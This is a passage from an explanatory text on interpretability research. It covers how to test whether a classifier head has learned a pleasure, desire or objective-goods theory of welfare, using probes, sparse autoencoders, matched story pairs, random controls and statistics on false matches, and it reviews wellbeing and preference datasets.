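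### Maps of what affected an answer

Lee and colleagues also propose a way to choose a head without target labels. An *attribution map* marks the parts of an input that most affected a head's prediction. They used Grad-CAM, which makes these maps for pictures, on source images that pair a handwritten digit with a car or truck. Both heads made the same prediction, but one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Someone who knows that the label concerns vehicles can pick the right head from a single image. Lee and colleagues show seven such images but don't report how often people choose correctly.

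Location was enough there because the two concepts occupy separate halves of the picture. But pleasure and satisfied desire often appear in the same sentence. A reader of "She trained, loved the ward" learns that Ana enjoyed her work and that she got what she wanted. A map of a text gives each word a score. If "wanted" scores high in Colin's story, the head could be detecting whether he got his wish or just responding to the word.

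A map can still count against an explanation. A desire head has to use the end of Colin's first sentence, "that is how he spent his life", because that is where we learn that he got his wish. If "wanted" has nearly all the weight and those words almost none, the head is probably not tracking whether desires are satisfied.

### Probes, concept vectors and named concepts

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a network's internal numbers. A researcher gives it the network's representations of some stories, along with judges' marks for whether each person got what they wanted. If the probe can predict the marks for new stories, the representations contain information about whether people got what they wanted. The researcher should also compare the probe's score with its score on meaningless marks, because a flexible probe can learn to predict marks even when the network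 hasn't learned the concept.

In DivDis, the three heads share every layer except the last, so a probe of the shared layers gives the same result for all of them and can't show which head uses the information.

*Concept vectors* connect a concept to a particular head. In the version that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, researchers choose a concept, find the direction that corresponds to it, and measure how that direction relates to the network's predictions (summarized in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026). A one-layer head multiplies the story's numbers by a list of weights *w* and adds up the results, so a step along the concept's direction *v* changes the head's score by *w · v* for every story.

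The result can mislead when two concepts have similar directions. Suppose the directions for pleasure and satisfied desire, each of length one, have a dot product of 0.8. A head that uses only the pleasure direction will score 1 for pleasure and 0.8 for desire. If the researcher tests only for desire, she will think she has found a desire head. If she finds the directions from the source stories, where the two concepts always coincide, she will get the same direction for both. She needs marked examples of people like Colin and Pavel to tell the two concepts apart.

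Another approach builds the concepts into the network. A *concept bottleneck model* first detects a fixed list of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then classifies using only those. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) tests whether the names are accurate by swapping parts between separately trained models. If "red" means red in both models, the detector from one should work with the classifier from the other.

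Swapping lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on photographs of 200 bird species labelled for 112 attributes. With pictures of coloured shapes, the researchers gradually reduced how much training rewarded correct concepts. The models still classified almost perfectly, but after a swap their accuracy fell to chance, and so did the detectors' agreement with the true concepts. The unit named "red" helped the model classify without detecting red.

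A bottleneck for the life stories could have three units, named pleasure, desire and objective goods. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez warn that if wings always appear against a blue background, a wing detector trained on correct labels may still learn to detect the background. Similarly, a unit named "desire" could learn to detect pleasure in the source stories. Swapping wouldn't reveal this if both models had made the same mistake.

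### Descriptions in plain language

A language model can propose what distinguishes two groups of texts, and a program can then check the proposal on texts the model hasn't seen. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach. Its system showed GPT-3 five texts from each group at a time, collected 60 proposals, and ranked them by how well they distinguished 400 random pairs of texts. In 76 per cent of 54 classification tasks, one of the top five proposals matched or came close to a human description.

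Zhong, Zhang and colleagues then ran a harder test in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023). They planted two differences between groups of texts, one relevant to the user's stated goal and the other irrelevant but more obvious. For example, one group might have more texts about sport and be entirely in English, while the other is in French. When GPT-4 was given the goal, it found the relevant difference 27 per cent of the time if a second model checked its proposals, and 8 per cent of the time without the check. Today's models would probably score higher, but there would still be reason to check their proposals.

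The check gives each description a validity score, which is the share of the first group that it fits minus the share of the second. This score depends heavily on which groups we compare. Suppose the second head is a perfect desire head, and we compare the 500 stories it classifies as going well with the 500 it classifies as going badly. "Enjoys life" fits 400 of the first group and 100 of the second, so its validity is 0.6. This result comes entirely from the ordinary lives, where pleasure and desire coincide, and could lead us to mistake the head for a pleasure head. Within the disagreement set, "enjoys life" fits 50 of the 150 stories that the head classifies as going well and 100 of the 150 that it classifies as going badly. Its validity there is −0.33, while "gets what they most want" scores 1.

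Real scores are much lower. Zhong and colleagues used their 2023 system to compare two language classifiers on texts that one got right and the other got wrong. The system found a difference in how often the texts had an informal tone, with a validity of 0.24 according to the automatic check but only 0.08 according to human judges. The automatic score was also higher than the human one in the four other examples they present in detail. Across all 13 descriptions that held up in human checks, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.71. An automatic check is therefore useful for making a shortlist, but people should check the final description. Even if it is true, a description with a validity of 0.08 explains very little of how two classifiers differ.

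A better test of understanding is whether a description lets someone predict what a classifier will do. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) gave a language model sample inputs and two classifiers' answers, and asked it to describe how the classifiers differed. A second language model then used the description and one classifier's answers to new inputs to predict the other's answers. The inputs were rows of figures, such as medical measurements, so we don't yet know whether the method works on stories.

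They report up to 80 per cent overall accuracy for pairs of decision trees that differed on 20 to 25 per cent of inputs. A predictor that ignored the description and copied the first classifier's answers would do about as well, scoring 75 to 80 per cent. When the description could also use the trees' structure, accuracy rose to 90 per cent, more than copying could achieve.

Doda and colleagues also score the disagreements separately. In one setting, with a simpler kind of classifier, the predictor was right 83 per cent of the time when the two classifiers agreed and 64 per cent when they disagreed. Copying the other classifier's answers would give 100 and 0 per cent, so the predictor captured some of the differences between them. For the life stories, only the score on disagreements would help, since any description of a good life will predict the answers about Ana and Tom.

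### Features from sparse autoencoders

A language model can propose only what it detects in the examples it reads. Researchers can search a whole collection with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each text's list of numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active. They call the entries features, and many features respond to a single recognizable idea.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use these features to explain an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

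1. Train a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts.
2. Select the features that best predict the outcome.
3. Show a language model texts on which a feature is strongly or weakly active, ask it to describe the difference, and keep the description that best predicts which texts are which.

They prove that a good description of a predictive feature must also be predictive. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without something. Then

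S(description) ≥ S(feature) − mismatch

where the mismatch measures how often the description and the feature pick out different texts. If a feature separates the outcomes by 0.5 and the mismatch is 0.2, the description must separate them by at least 0.3.

In tests with known topics, the descriptions matched the right topics with an average F1 score between 0.47 and 0.67. (F1 combines the share of selected texts that belong to a topic with the share of the topic's texts that were selected, and 1 is perfect.) On headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of the method's 60 descriptions predicted the outcome on new texts, compared with 24 for the best rival method. Most individual effects were weak, though. Given two headlines with different click rates, using a single description to choose the more popular one gave the right answer 51 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with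 50 per cent for guessing.

To use HypotheSAEs on the second head, a researcher would use the head's answers as the outcome and include only the disagreement set. She might find two features that a language model describes as "achieves a lifelong aim" and "states what a person wanted". There are often features for wording and formatting too. When *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the outputs of language models, its descriptions included polite offers of further help, as well as malformed characters and backticks.

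If both features predict the head's answers, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) offers a way to separate them. Its method selects features while holding constant other factors the researcher names, such as whether a story contains "wanted". This works only if some stories contain the word without a satisfied desire, or a satisfied desire without the word.

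Even then, HypotheSAEs would show what in the stories predicts the head's answers, not what the head computes, because its features come from a separate model. Kerrigan and colleagues instead train the autoencoder on the classifier's own internal numbers. In their example, a classifier of news articles had 6,144 features, eight of them active for each word or part of a word. Their tool, SAEfarer, ranks features by how often the classifier makes a particular mistake when they are active. For the life stories, we could rank features by how often one head answers "well" and another "badly" when they are active.

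Five doctoral students who work on interpretability tried the tool for half an hour each. They found it useful, but some came across features that they couldn't interpret or that didn't respond to test sentences as expected. Kerrigan and colleagues didn't measure how often the students' interpretations were correct.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. If so, they would be most useful on the second head for finding nuisance rules that nobody has thought of. We already know the three theories of welfare, so we can test for them directly.

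### Changing one thing at a time

None of these methods rules out that the head responds to a different feature, one that occurs in the same stories as the feature the researcher has in mind. To rule this out, the researcher can write a *matched pair*, two versions of a story that differ in only one respect, and compare the head's answers. If the answer changes, that difference caused it. Atanov and colleagues tested their green-pixel rule in a similar way.

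To separate satisfied desire from the word "wanted", we need to vary both. The four versions below change only Colin's wish and the verb. In all of them, he spends his life counting grass, the counting bores him and his back aches.

| Version | Desire head | "Wanted" head | Pleasure or objective-goods head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin wanted to count grass | well | well | badly |
| Colin longed to count grass | well | badly | badly |
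| Colin wanted to go to sea | badly | well | badly |
| Colin longed to go to sea | badly | badly | badly |

Changing Colin's wish leaves the rest of his life alone. Keeping the wish and changing what happens, for example by having a park keeper stop him from counting, would also change how he spends his days, and perhaps his boredom and achievements. Someone who longs for the sea may be unhappier counting grass, but Colin's life already goes badly on the pleasure reading, and a little more unhappiness wouldn't change that.

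A head could also learn the shortcut of looking for repetition, because in the versions where Colin gets his wish, counting grass appears in the story twice, once as his wish and once as his life. In "Colin longed to stop counting grass, and counting grass is how he spent his life", the repetition remains but Colin doesn't get his wish, so a desire head should classify it as going badly. "Colin's landlord wanted the grass counted" restores the original word, "wanted", without giving Colin the wish.

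A head might also track whether people *think* they got what they wanted. For example, a climber might want above all to be the first person to reach a certain summit. She reaches it and believes for the rest of her life that she was first. In one version she is right, and in the other a stranger had secretly been there a month earlier. Her experience is the same in both. On the desire reading, her life goes well only in the first version, but a head that tracks whether she thinks she succeeded will classify both versions the same way.

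One edited story proves little, so the researcher should write many pairs and report how often the head's answer changes when satisfaction changes and how often it changes when only the wording does. A desire head should have a high first rate and a low second rate. Both rates are needed because a head that never changes its answer would do perfectly on the pairs that differ only in wording.

### Telling the desire theory from blends

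If the second head passes these tests, it responds to satisfied desire, but it may also respond to other things. Each of the 64 rules that combine the three readings gives a different set of answers on the six kinds of disagreement, so those answers distinguish all the rules. The last column below shows how often each rule agrees with the desire reading across all 1,000 stories in the pile.

| Rule for a life going well | Marcus | Colin | Ruth | Dee | Pavel | Old doctor | Agreement (%) |
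|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | badly | well | badly | well | badly | well | 100 |
| Pleasure | well | badly | badly | well | well | badly | 80 |
| Objective goods | badly | badly | well | badly | well | well | 80 |
| At least two of the three | badly | badly | badly | well | well | well | 90 |
| Desire, plus pleasure or objective goods | badly | badly | badly | well | badly | well | 95 |
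| Desire, or else both of the others | badly | well | badly | well | well | well | 95 |

The rule in the fifth row amounts to a different theory from the desire theory, because it counts getting what you want as good for you only if your life is also enjoyable or worthwhile. A researcher who saw 95 per cent agreement would probably still announce a desire head, since the two theories differ only over people like Colin. The rule in the last row differs from the desire theory only over people like Pavel. Stories about people like Colin and Pavel therefore matter most for testing a supposed desire head, because satisfied desire is the only thing Colin has and the only thing Pavel lacks. For a supposed pleasure head, the equivalent stories would be Marcus's and the old doctor's.

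The table treats each condition as present or absent, so a head that weighs pleasure against satisfied desire, as the diagonal rule does, could give all six of the desire theory's answers if satisfied desire counted for more. To distinguish this head from a desire head, we could write several versions of Colin's story, from mild boredom to constant agony, with his wish granted in every one. A desire head will classify them all as going well, while a head that weighs the two will switch to "badly" once the pain is bad enough.

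The researcher can then show new readers only the desire reading and ask them to predict the head's answers to fresh stories of all six kinds. She should repeat the whole test on heads from other training runs. If the readers predict well each time, the head meets the standard for a match with the desire reading.

A researcher may still want to know which desire theory a head matches. She can test it with a story about Parfit's addict, written so that he would rather not live as he does. A head that adds up satisfied desires one by one will classify his life as going well, while a head that follows his global preferences will classify it as going badly.

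## How often meaningless groups get convincing descriptions

We can use matched pairs and predictions on fresh stories to test a guess about what a head has learned, but such guesses are easy to make. A reader given twenty life stories picked at random, and told that a classifier had grouped them, would probably find something that many of them share, such as a lonely childhood or a late change of career. To judge a description of a real head, we therefore need to know how often people and programs produce equally good descriptions of meaningless groups.

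### People describing a classifier's mistakes

A *slice discovery algorithm* searches a classifier's mistakes for groups of inputs that share a visible cause. For example, a company testing a self-driving car might conclude from one group of photographs that its software misses stop signs in snow. Developers had usually judged these algorithms by whether the groups looked coherent. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) checked whether the conclusions people drew from the groups were true.

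The study used a network that detects objects in everyday photographs, and tested it on five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two algorithms, DOMINO and PlaneSpot, each supplied 20 groups of photographs on which the network did badly. A naive baseline supplied another 20 by picking at random from the photographs in which the network had missed the object. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at 20 photographs, described the kind of photograph on which the network does badly, and marked which of the 20 fitted their description.

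The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the groups | Photographs (of 20) that fitted the description | Correct descriptions (%) |
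|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 12.9 | 73 |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49 |
| Random mistakes | 8.8 | 35 |

DOMINO's lead over the random mistakes was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. PlaneSpot's groups looked as coherent as DOMINO's, and the students found both easier to describe than the random groups. Yet about half the descriptions of PlaneSpot's groups were wrong.

Coherence didn't predict correctness. Across the two algorithms' groups, the number of photographs that fitted a description had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with whether the description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all descriptions of these groups.

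Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms select for mistakes. Suppose a network detects giraffes behind fences as reliably as any other giraffes. It will still miss some, and an algorithm can put twenty of those in a group. Anyone who looks at the group will write "giraffes behind fences", which fits the photographs but wrongly implies that fences make the network more likely to miss a giraffe.

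Reading the stories on which two heads disagree most carries the same risk. Seventeen of the twenty stories that the second head most confidently classifies as going well, and the first as going badly, might be about people who got their wish. That wouldn't show that the second head classifies a life as going well whenever the person gets their wish. To test that, we need new stories about such people, chosen without looking at the heads' answers.

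The students also disagreed with each other. Three students described each group, and all three descriptions meant the same thing for only 25 per cent of the two algorithms' groups. All three described one such group as "broccoli on pizza". For 30 per cent of the groups, all three descriptions were different. Another researcher may well give a different name to a head that one researcher calls "the desire head".

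Even a random sample of mistakes contains information, so the 35 per cent for random mistakes is not the rate at which people succeed in describing pure noise. If a network misses 60 per cent of trains photographed at night and 20 per cent of other trains, and one train in ten is photographed at night, then a quarter of the trains it misses will be night trains, which an observant student could notice. The study was also small and covered only one network. Its clearest lesson is that checking whether descriptions fit the photographs is not enough, because on that test alone PlaneSpot would have looked as good as DOMINO.

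### Spotting the intruder

People can also show that they recognize a group without describing it. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) developed a test of such recognition for *topic models*, programs that look for themes in a collection of documents. Each theme, or topic, is a list of words with probabilities. Researchers had usually assumed that the topics meant something to people.

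In the *word intrusion* test, a person sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people pick "apple" out of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they have to guess, with a one in six chance of being right.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 encyclopedia articles, and eight paid online workers attempted each test of the topics. The kind of model that usually predicted unseen documents best produced the topics that people found hardest to recognize. In one mostly political topic from another model, people thought "taxis" was out of place, although the model had included it. A better statistical fit can come with less recognizable groups, so the head with the lowest loss may not be the easiest to interpret.

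For the life stories, we could show a reader five disputed stories that a head classifies as going well and one that it classifies as going badly. But the result would be hard to interpret whether the head passed or failed. A head that relies on the word "wanted" might pass, because the people in its group also got what they wanted. A true desire head might fail, because its group includes Colin, Dee and the old doctor, and a reader might pick out Dee as the only one who enjoys herself. Chang and colleagues noticed a similar problem with closely related topics, where a word from one can look like the intruder in another.

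*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes *coherence*, the quality that intrusion tests measure, as readers' sense that a set of words belongs to a category they can identify. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) reports that researchers have seldom, if ever, used word intrusion on specialist collections, partly because human judgments are expensive. It adds a task in which people judge whether a set of words mixes two topics. Researchers could adapt this task to heads by testing whether readers notice when a set of stories combines two patterns of disagreement. If they don't, the heads may differ over something readers can't see.

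Tests with people can have loopholes too. Chang and colleagues also asked people which of four topics didn't belong to a document, and scored a model by comparing the probabilities it had given to the correct answer and to the topic people chose. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) showed that a model can do well on this score, whatever people choose, by giving every topic almost the same probability.

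### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Programs that explain networks can also find meaning in almost anything, and researchers have measured this by giving them something meaningless to explain. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested probes this way. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, then trained probes to predict both these labels and real grammatical ones. A probe can learn the random labels only by memorizing words. Some popular kinds of probe did well on both tasks, so their high scores on grammar were weak evidence that the network encoded it.

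A year earlier, Julius Adebayo and colleagues had tested attribution maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and drawing the maps again. Some methods produced almost the same maps, with the outline of the object still visible, although the network could no longer recognize anything. Grad-CAM, which Lee and colleagues used to tell their digit head from their vehicle head, passed this test.

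*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity was related to the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested so many places without correcting for the number of tests that some were bound to look significant.

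The paper compares probes of a trained language model, BERT, with probes of 100 copies of BERT whose weights are random. In telling positive film reviews from negative ones, probes of every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes of the random copies at any layer. In identifying parts of speech, only probes of the trained model's middle layers did clearly better than those of the random copies. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have greatly overestimated the effect of training.

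The question is more pressing for sparse autoencoders because a language model usually writes the descriptions of their features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia transformers, which are language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. A large language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used its descriptions to judge which words in other passages the features responded to.

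In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions of features in random networks scored about as well as the descriptions of features in trained ones. Some sound sophisticated. One feature from a random network was described as representing "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", but it responds to the letters "Stark". The passages that activated it most strongly mention Starkville, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions, and the comic-book hero Tony Stark.

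Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. Each feature has a rule for when it is active and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction of the network's numbers. In one version, the directions started at random and had to stay near their starting points. A language model's descriptions of these features predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate them, compared with 90 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder and 50 per cent for guessing. Their examples from partly random autoencoders include a feature for "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which would look useful to a researcher studying welfare.

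This result is less damaging than it sounds, because "near" allowed each direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees, which is a lot of freedom in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and the rules for when features are active could change without limit. When Korznikov and colleagues froze those rules at random instead, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. Even so, the mean score hardly fell when directions had to stay near random starting points, so it can't show that the directions were learned. In a separate test with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs captured 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

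### What a good description of a random network does not prove

A random network hasn't learned anything, but it turns the same word into the same numbers every time, so much of the information in a text survives. Heap and colleagues confirmed how much this consistency matters with another control, in which every occurrence of a word got new random numbers. Descriptions of the features from that control scored close to chance.

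A feature for "Stark" is a real regularity in the text, even though the network did not learn it and the language model described it badly. Grammar is also a regularity in the text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the outer layers of BERT lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information enters with the words themselves. It also tested how well probes could read the locations of places from their names. The numbers that entered the network already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained network's final layers did clearly better than random ones. Training improved the result, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

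Heap and colleagues likewise say that their result doesn't show that autoencoders miss what trained networks learn. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. In the later layers of trained networks, features responded to many different words, and some still fitted their descriptions well. The average score didn't reflect this difference. Random networks also scored relatively badly when the models were small, which agrees with an earlier study that found a clear gap between random and trained one-layer networks. Another earlier study found a considerable gap for chess-playing networks.

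A stricter procedure can also find almost no features that pass in random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features directly in the numbers of three language models and repeated the search on a random, untrained copy of each. None of 175 features reached the required score of 0.75 in two of the copies, and 11 did in the third. A search without preset concepts found one feature in 600 attempts, and it responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". These counts are rough because there was only one untrained copy of each model.

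Suppose we attach a welfare head to an untrained network, train only the head on the source labels, and find that it follows the pleasure reading. The match might be a fluke, but it might also be genuine. Words such as "loved", "delighted" and "miserable" carry much of the information about pleasure, so the head could follow the pleasure reading even though the network had learned nothing about pleasure. To measure how often people find meaning where there is none, we therefore need groups that are known to be meaningless, such as those made by shuffling a head's answers among the disputed stories.

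### The arithmetic of looking for a match

Even shuffled answers will match a theory of welfare sometimes. Suppose a researcher tests a head on 20 disputed stories and decides that agreeing with a reading on at least 15 counts as a match. If the head's answers are coin flips, the chance of a match with any one reading is

[C(20, 15) + C(20, 16) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2<sup>20</sup> = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1 per cent

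where C(20, 15) is the number of ways to choose 15 stories from 20. A researcher who tested one head against one reading could reasonably be impressed. But with four heads and three readings, there are 12 comparisons. If they are independent, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 0.0207)<sup>12</sup> ≈ 22 per cent

The comparisons aren't quite independent, because a head that agrees with hedonism on most disputed stories can't also agree with desire theory on most of them. If the stories are spread fairly evenly over the six rows, correcting for this raises the figure only to about 23 per cent. So more than one researcher in five would find a "hedonist head" or a "desire head", even though every head's answers were coin tosses.

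The chance rises quickly when the researcher has more freedom. If she trains the four heads ten times and keeps the best match, she makes 120 comparisons and the chance is about 92 per cent. If she trains them once but would recognize any of the 64 rules that combine the three readings, she should expect about five matches among her four heads. Some of these will be the bizarre mixtures, but others will sound like theories that a philosopher might defend.

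Raising the threshold to 17 of 20 stories cuts the chance of a false match among 12 comparisons to about 1.5 per cent. Using more stories reduces the chance further. With 100 stories, a coin-flip head has less than a one in three million chance of agreeing with a given reading on at least 75.

But Benoit and colleagues found that real heads follow regular patterns, and a regular pattern can resemble a theory much more often than random answers would. For example, a head that follows the majority of the three theories agrees with each theory in four of the six rows. A random draw of 20 disputed stories will rarely represent the rows equally, so this head has about a 79 per cent chance of agreeing with at least one theory on 15 or more stories. Drawing equal numbers from all six rows solves this problem, because the head then agrees with each theory on exactly two thirds of the stories, but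 it wouldn't expose the head that follows the word "wanted".

### Five safeguards

These calculations and studies suggest how a researcher should look for a match. For the life stories, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Fix the readings in advance. Before training, write down the readings, their verdicts on every test story and the score that will count as a match. This keeps the number of comparisons at 12. It also prevents a "desire head" that fails on Parfit's stranger from becoming a "desires about one's own life head" afterwards.
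2. Use fresh cases. Search for matches with one set of disputed stories, then test the best match on another. A coin-flip head that got through the search has only a 2.1 per cent chance of reaching 15 out of 20 again.
3. Repeat the training. Treat further runs as tests of the original match, not as more chances to find one. If the heads toss coins, the chance that the same reading will find a match in each of three runs is only about 0.16 per cent.
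4. Have people name the groups blind. They should not know which head produced a group, whether any head did, or which theory the researcher hopes to find.
5. Include random controls, and put them through every step that the real heads go through.

Descriptions, like verdicts, should be tested on new cases. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scores each description both on the texts a language model used to write it and on texts the model never saw. On the unseen texts, scores fell more for ordinary networks than for networks with few connections, because more of the ordinary networks' scores had been close to what a random description would get.

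Repeated runs guard against chance results, but they don't rule out shortcuts. A head that relies on the word "wanted" could appear in every run, as the green-pixel rule did, so the rewording tests are still needed.

People who name the groups blind, without having heard of the three theories, may lack words for what a group has in common, but a philosopher who knows the theories will tend to see them in any group. One solution is to have people who don't know the theories describe the groups freely, then give readers who do know them a list of possible descriptions and ask which fits each group best. The list would include the three readings and several decoys, such as "lives in the countryside". Several people should describe each group, because the students in Johnson and colleagues' study agreed so rarely.

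Controls turn "this description is convincing" into a number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a simple calculation. If *B* controls go through the whole procedure and *c* of them score at least as well as the real head, then

p = (1 + c) / (B + 1)

With 20 controls, a head that beats all of them has a p-value of about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Testing four heads requires a stricter threshold, and therefore more controls, for the same reason that making 12 comparisons did. With at least 80 controls, a head that beats them all would pass the stricter threshold.

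This is feasible even with human readers. Eighty controls and four heads make 84 groups, so three descriptions of each would make 252. Johnson and colleagues' students described 12 groups in 30 to 55 minutes, so 21 readers could write them in about an hour each, though reading stories takes longer than looking at photographs. Other people would then use the descriptions to predict the answers on new stories, and those predictions would provide the scores.

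Shuffling a head's answers shows how well people can predict new cases when the groups have no pattern. Any head that follows a rule might beat that baseline, even if the rule is only about vocabulary. An untrained network shows how much of the distinction was already in the words. For a harder comparison, the researcher could group the stories by a consistent but irrelevant rule, such as whether the twentieth word has more than five letters. If readers' descriptions of those groups predict new cases as well as their descriptions of a head's groups do, the descriptions of the head's groups are no evidence that it has learned anything about welfare.

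## Divisions found in data on feelings and preferences

Several research groups have collected large numbers of human judgments about feelings and preferences. Some have used machines to divide these judgments and compared the parts with concepts that people can name. The judgments concern moments, video clips and chatbot answers rather than whole lives, so the exact question people answered matters.

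### What the labels measure

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a large collection of examples for testing whether language models can predict common moral judgments. Its utilitarianism part has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Workers wrote the scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they are "for the person in the scenario", taking the view of a typical American. In one pair, the person eats an apple that turns out to be sour in one scenario and a laundry detergent capsule in the other. Seven other workers checked each ranking, and the researchers dropped sets of scenarios whose ranking lacked majority support.

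These instructions clearly favour the pleasure reading. Marcus's years in the tank are pleasant for him, so under this reading it doesn't matter that he never wrote the novel. But a network trained on ETHICS is given only the rankings, not the instructions. Eating the apple is more pleasant than eating the detergent, but it is also what people would prefer and better for their health, so this pair fits all three readings.

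A language model trained on the rankings gave a score of 8.8 to saving 1,000 lives and 9.3 to saving a million. The small gap makes sense if the score tracks the rescuer's pleasure, but someone who counts moral achievement as an objective good might expect a larger gap. This is only weak evidence, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe some of the model's scores as reasonable and others as unreasonable.

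For the wellbeing dataset in *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022), workers watched pairs of silent video clips and chose the one they thought other workers would find more pleasant. Workers who were unsure could go by their own opinion or imagine standing next to the person filming. The labels therefore measure how pleasant a clip is for a viewer or bystander, who may feel quite differently from the person in it. For example, footage of Marcus in his tank would be unpleasant to watch, although he is delighted.

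A companion dataset records which of 27 emotions each clip evokes. One of them is satisfaction, which the instructions define as the good feeling you get when something you wanted happens. A fulfilled desire therefore counts only through the feeling it produces. The dataset would not record the recovery of Parfit's stranger, because Parfit doesn't hear about it.

The researchers measured pleasantness rather than satisfied preferences because, their appendix argues, one can occur without the other. They cite Rawls's grass counter and Parfit's addictive drug. These cases would best test a desire head, but the researchers use them as reasons to leave desire out of the labels.

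Mazeika and colleagues also kept a pair of clips only if at least eight of nine workers agreed on it. Such a filter would remove most of the life stories we need. If nine people judge whether a life is going well, and each is equally likely to hold any of the three readings, the chance that at least eight agree on a disputed story is only about 14 per cent, because the readings split two against one on every such story.

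The two video datasets allow one comparison between pleasantness and named feelings. A simple model that used only the joy ratings predicted 51 per cent of the pleasantness rankings, hardly better than guessing, while a model that used all 27 emotions predicted 89.6 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the presence of positive emotion isn't enough to predict degrees of pleasantness. This conclusion is too broad, because joy is only one positive emotion and a calm or funny clip can be pleasant without it. The result fits better with Parfit's doubt that all pleasures share a distinctive feeling. The models were given emotions that people had already named, so the result doesn't show that a machine would find them unaided.

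### A direction that follows pleasantness

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, came closer to letting a machine find its own division. They used *principal component analysis*, which takes the lists of numbers that represent a set of texts and finds the direction in which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on.

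They applied this to the ETHICS scenarios, using representations from several families of language models. They used the rankings only after the analysis, to decide which end of the first component meant "more pleasant" and where to put the threshold. With one OpenAI model, the first component alone ranked 73.9 per cent of new pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. BERT-large, an older model trained on all the rankings, had scored 74.6 per cent.

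Luck can't explain this result, even though it was one of the best among 14 models, five ways of wording the prompt and two ways of comparing scenarios, because the test used about 5,000 pairs. The result still calls for caution because workers had written the scenarios to differ in pleasantness. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios is a kind of supervision. In a collection of pleasant and unpleasant versions of similar events, pleasantness is a likely candidate for the direction of greatest variation.

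The paper's title refers to wellbeing, but the labels can show only that the component matches pleasantness. The match is loose, because the component gets a quarter of the pairs wrong and most of the pairs may also fit the other readings. Accuracy rose to 81.8 per cent in the best test with 300 components, so some of the later components, none of which the researchers named, must carry useful information.

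In the source life stories, where the three readings always agree, the first component would probably just run from good lives to bad ones.

### Components of preference

Chatbot developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the choices. These choices seem closer to desire than to pleasure, but they are choices between texts, and someone can prefer a polite answer without it improving her life.

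Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, broke up 550,000 of these comparisons. For each one, they subtracted the numbers representing the rejected answer from those representing the preferred answer. If φ stands for the numbers, the difference is

z = φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)

They then found the principal components of all the differences and treated each one as a separate reward model. One of their two main networks gave 2,048 components and the other gave 4,096.

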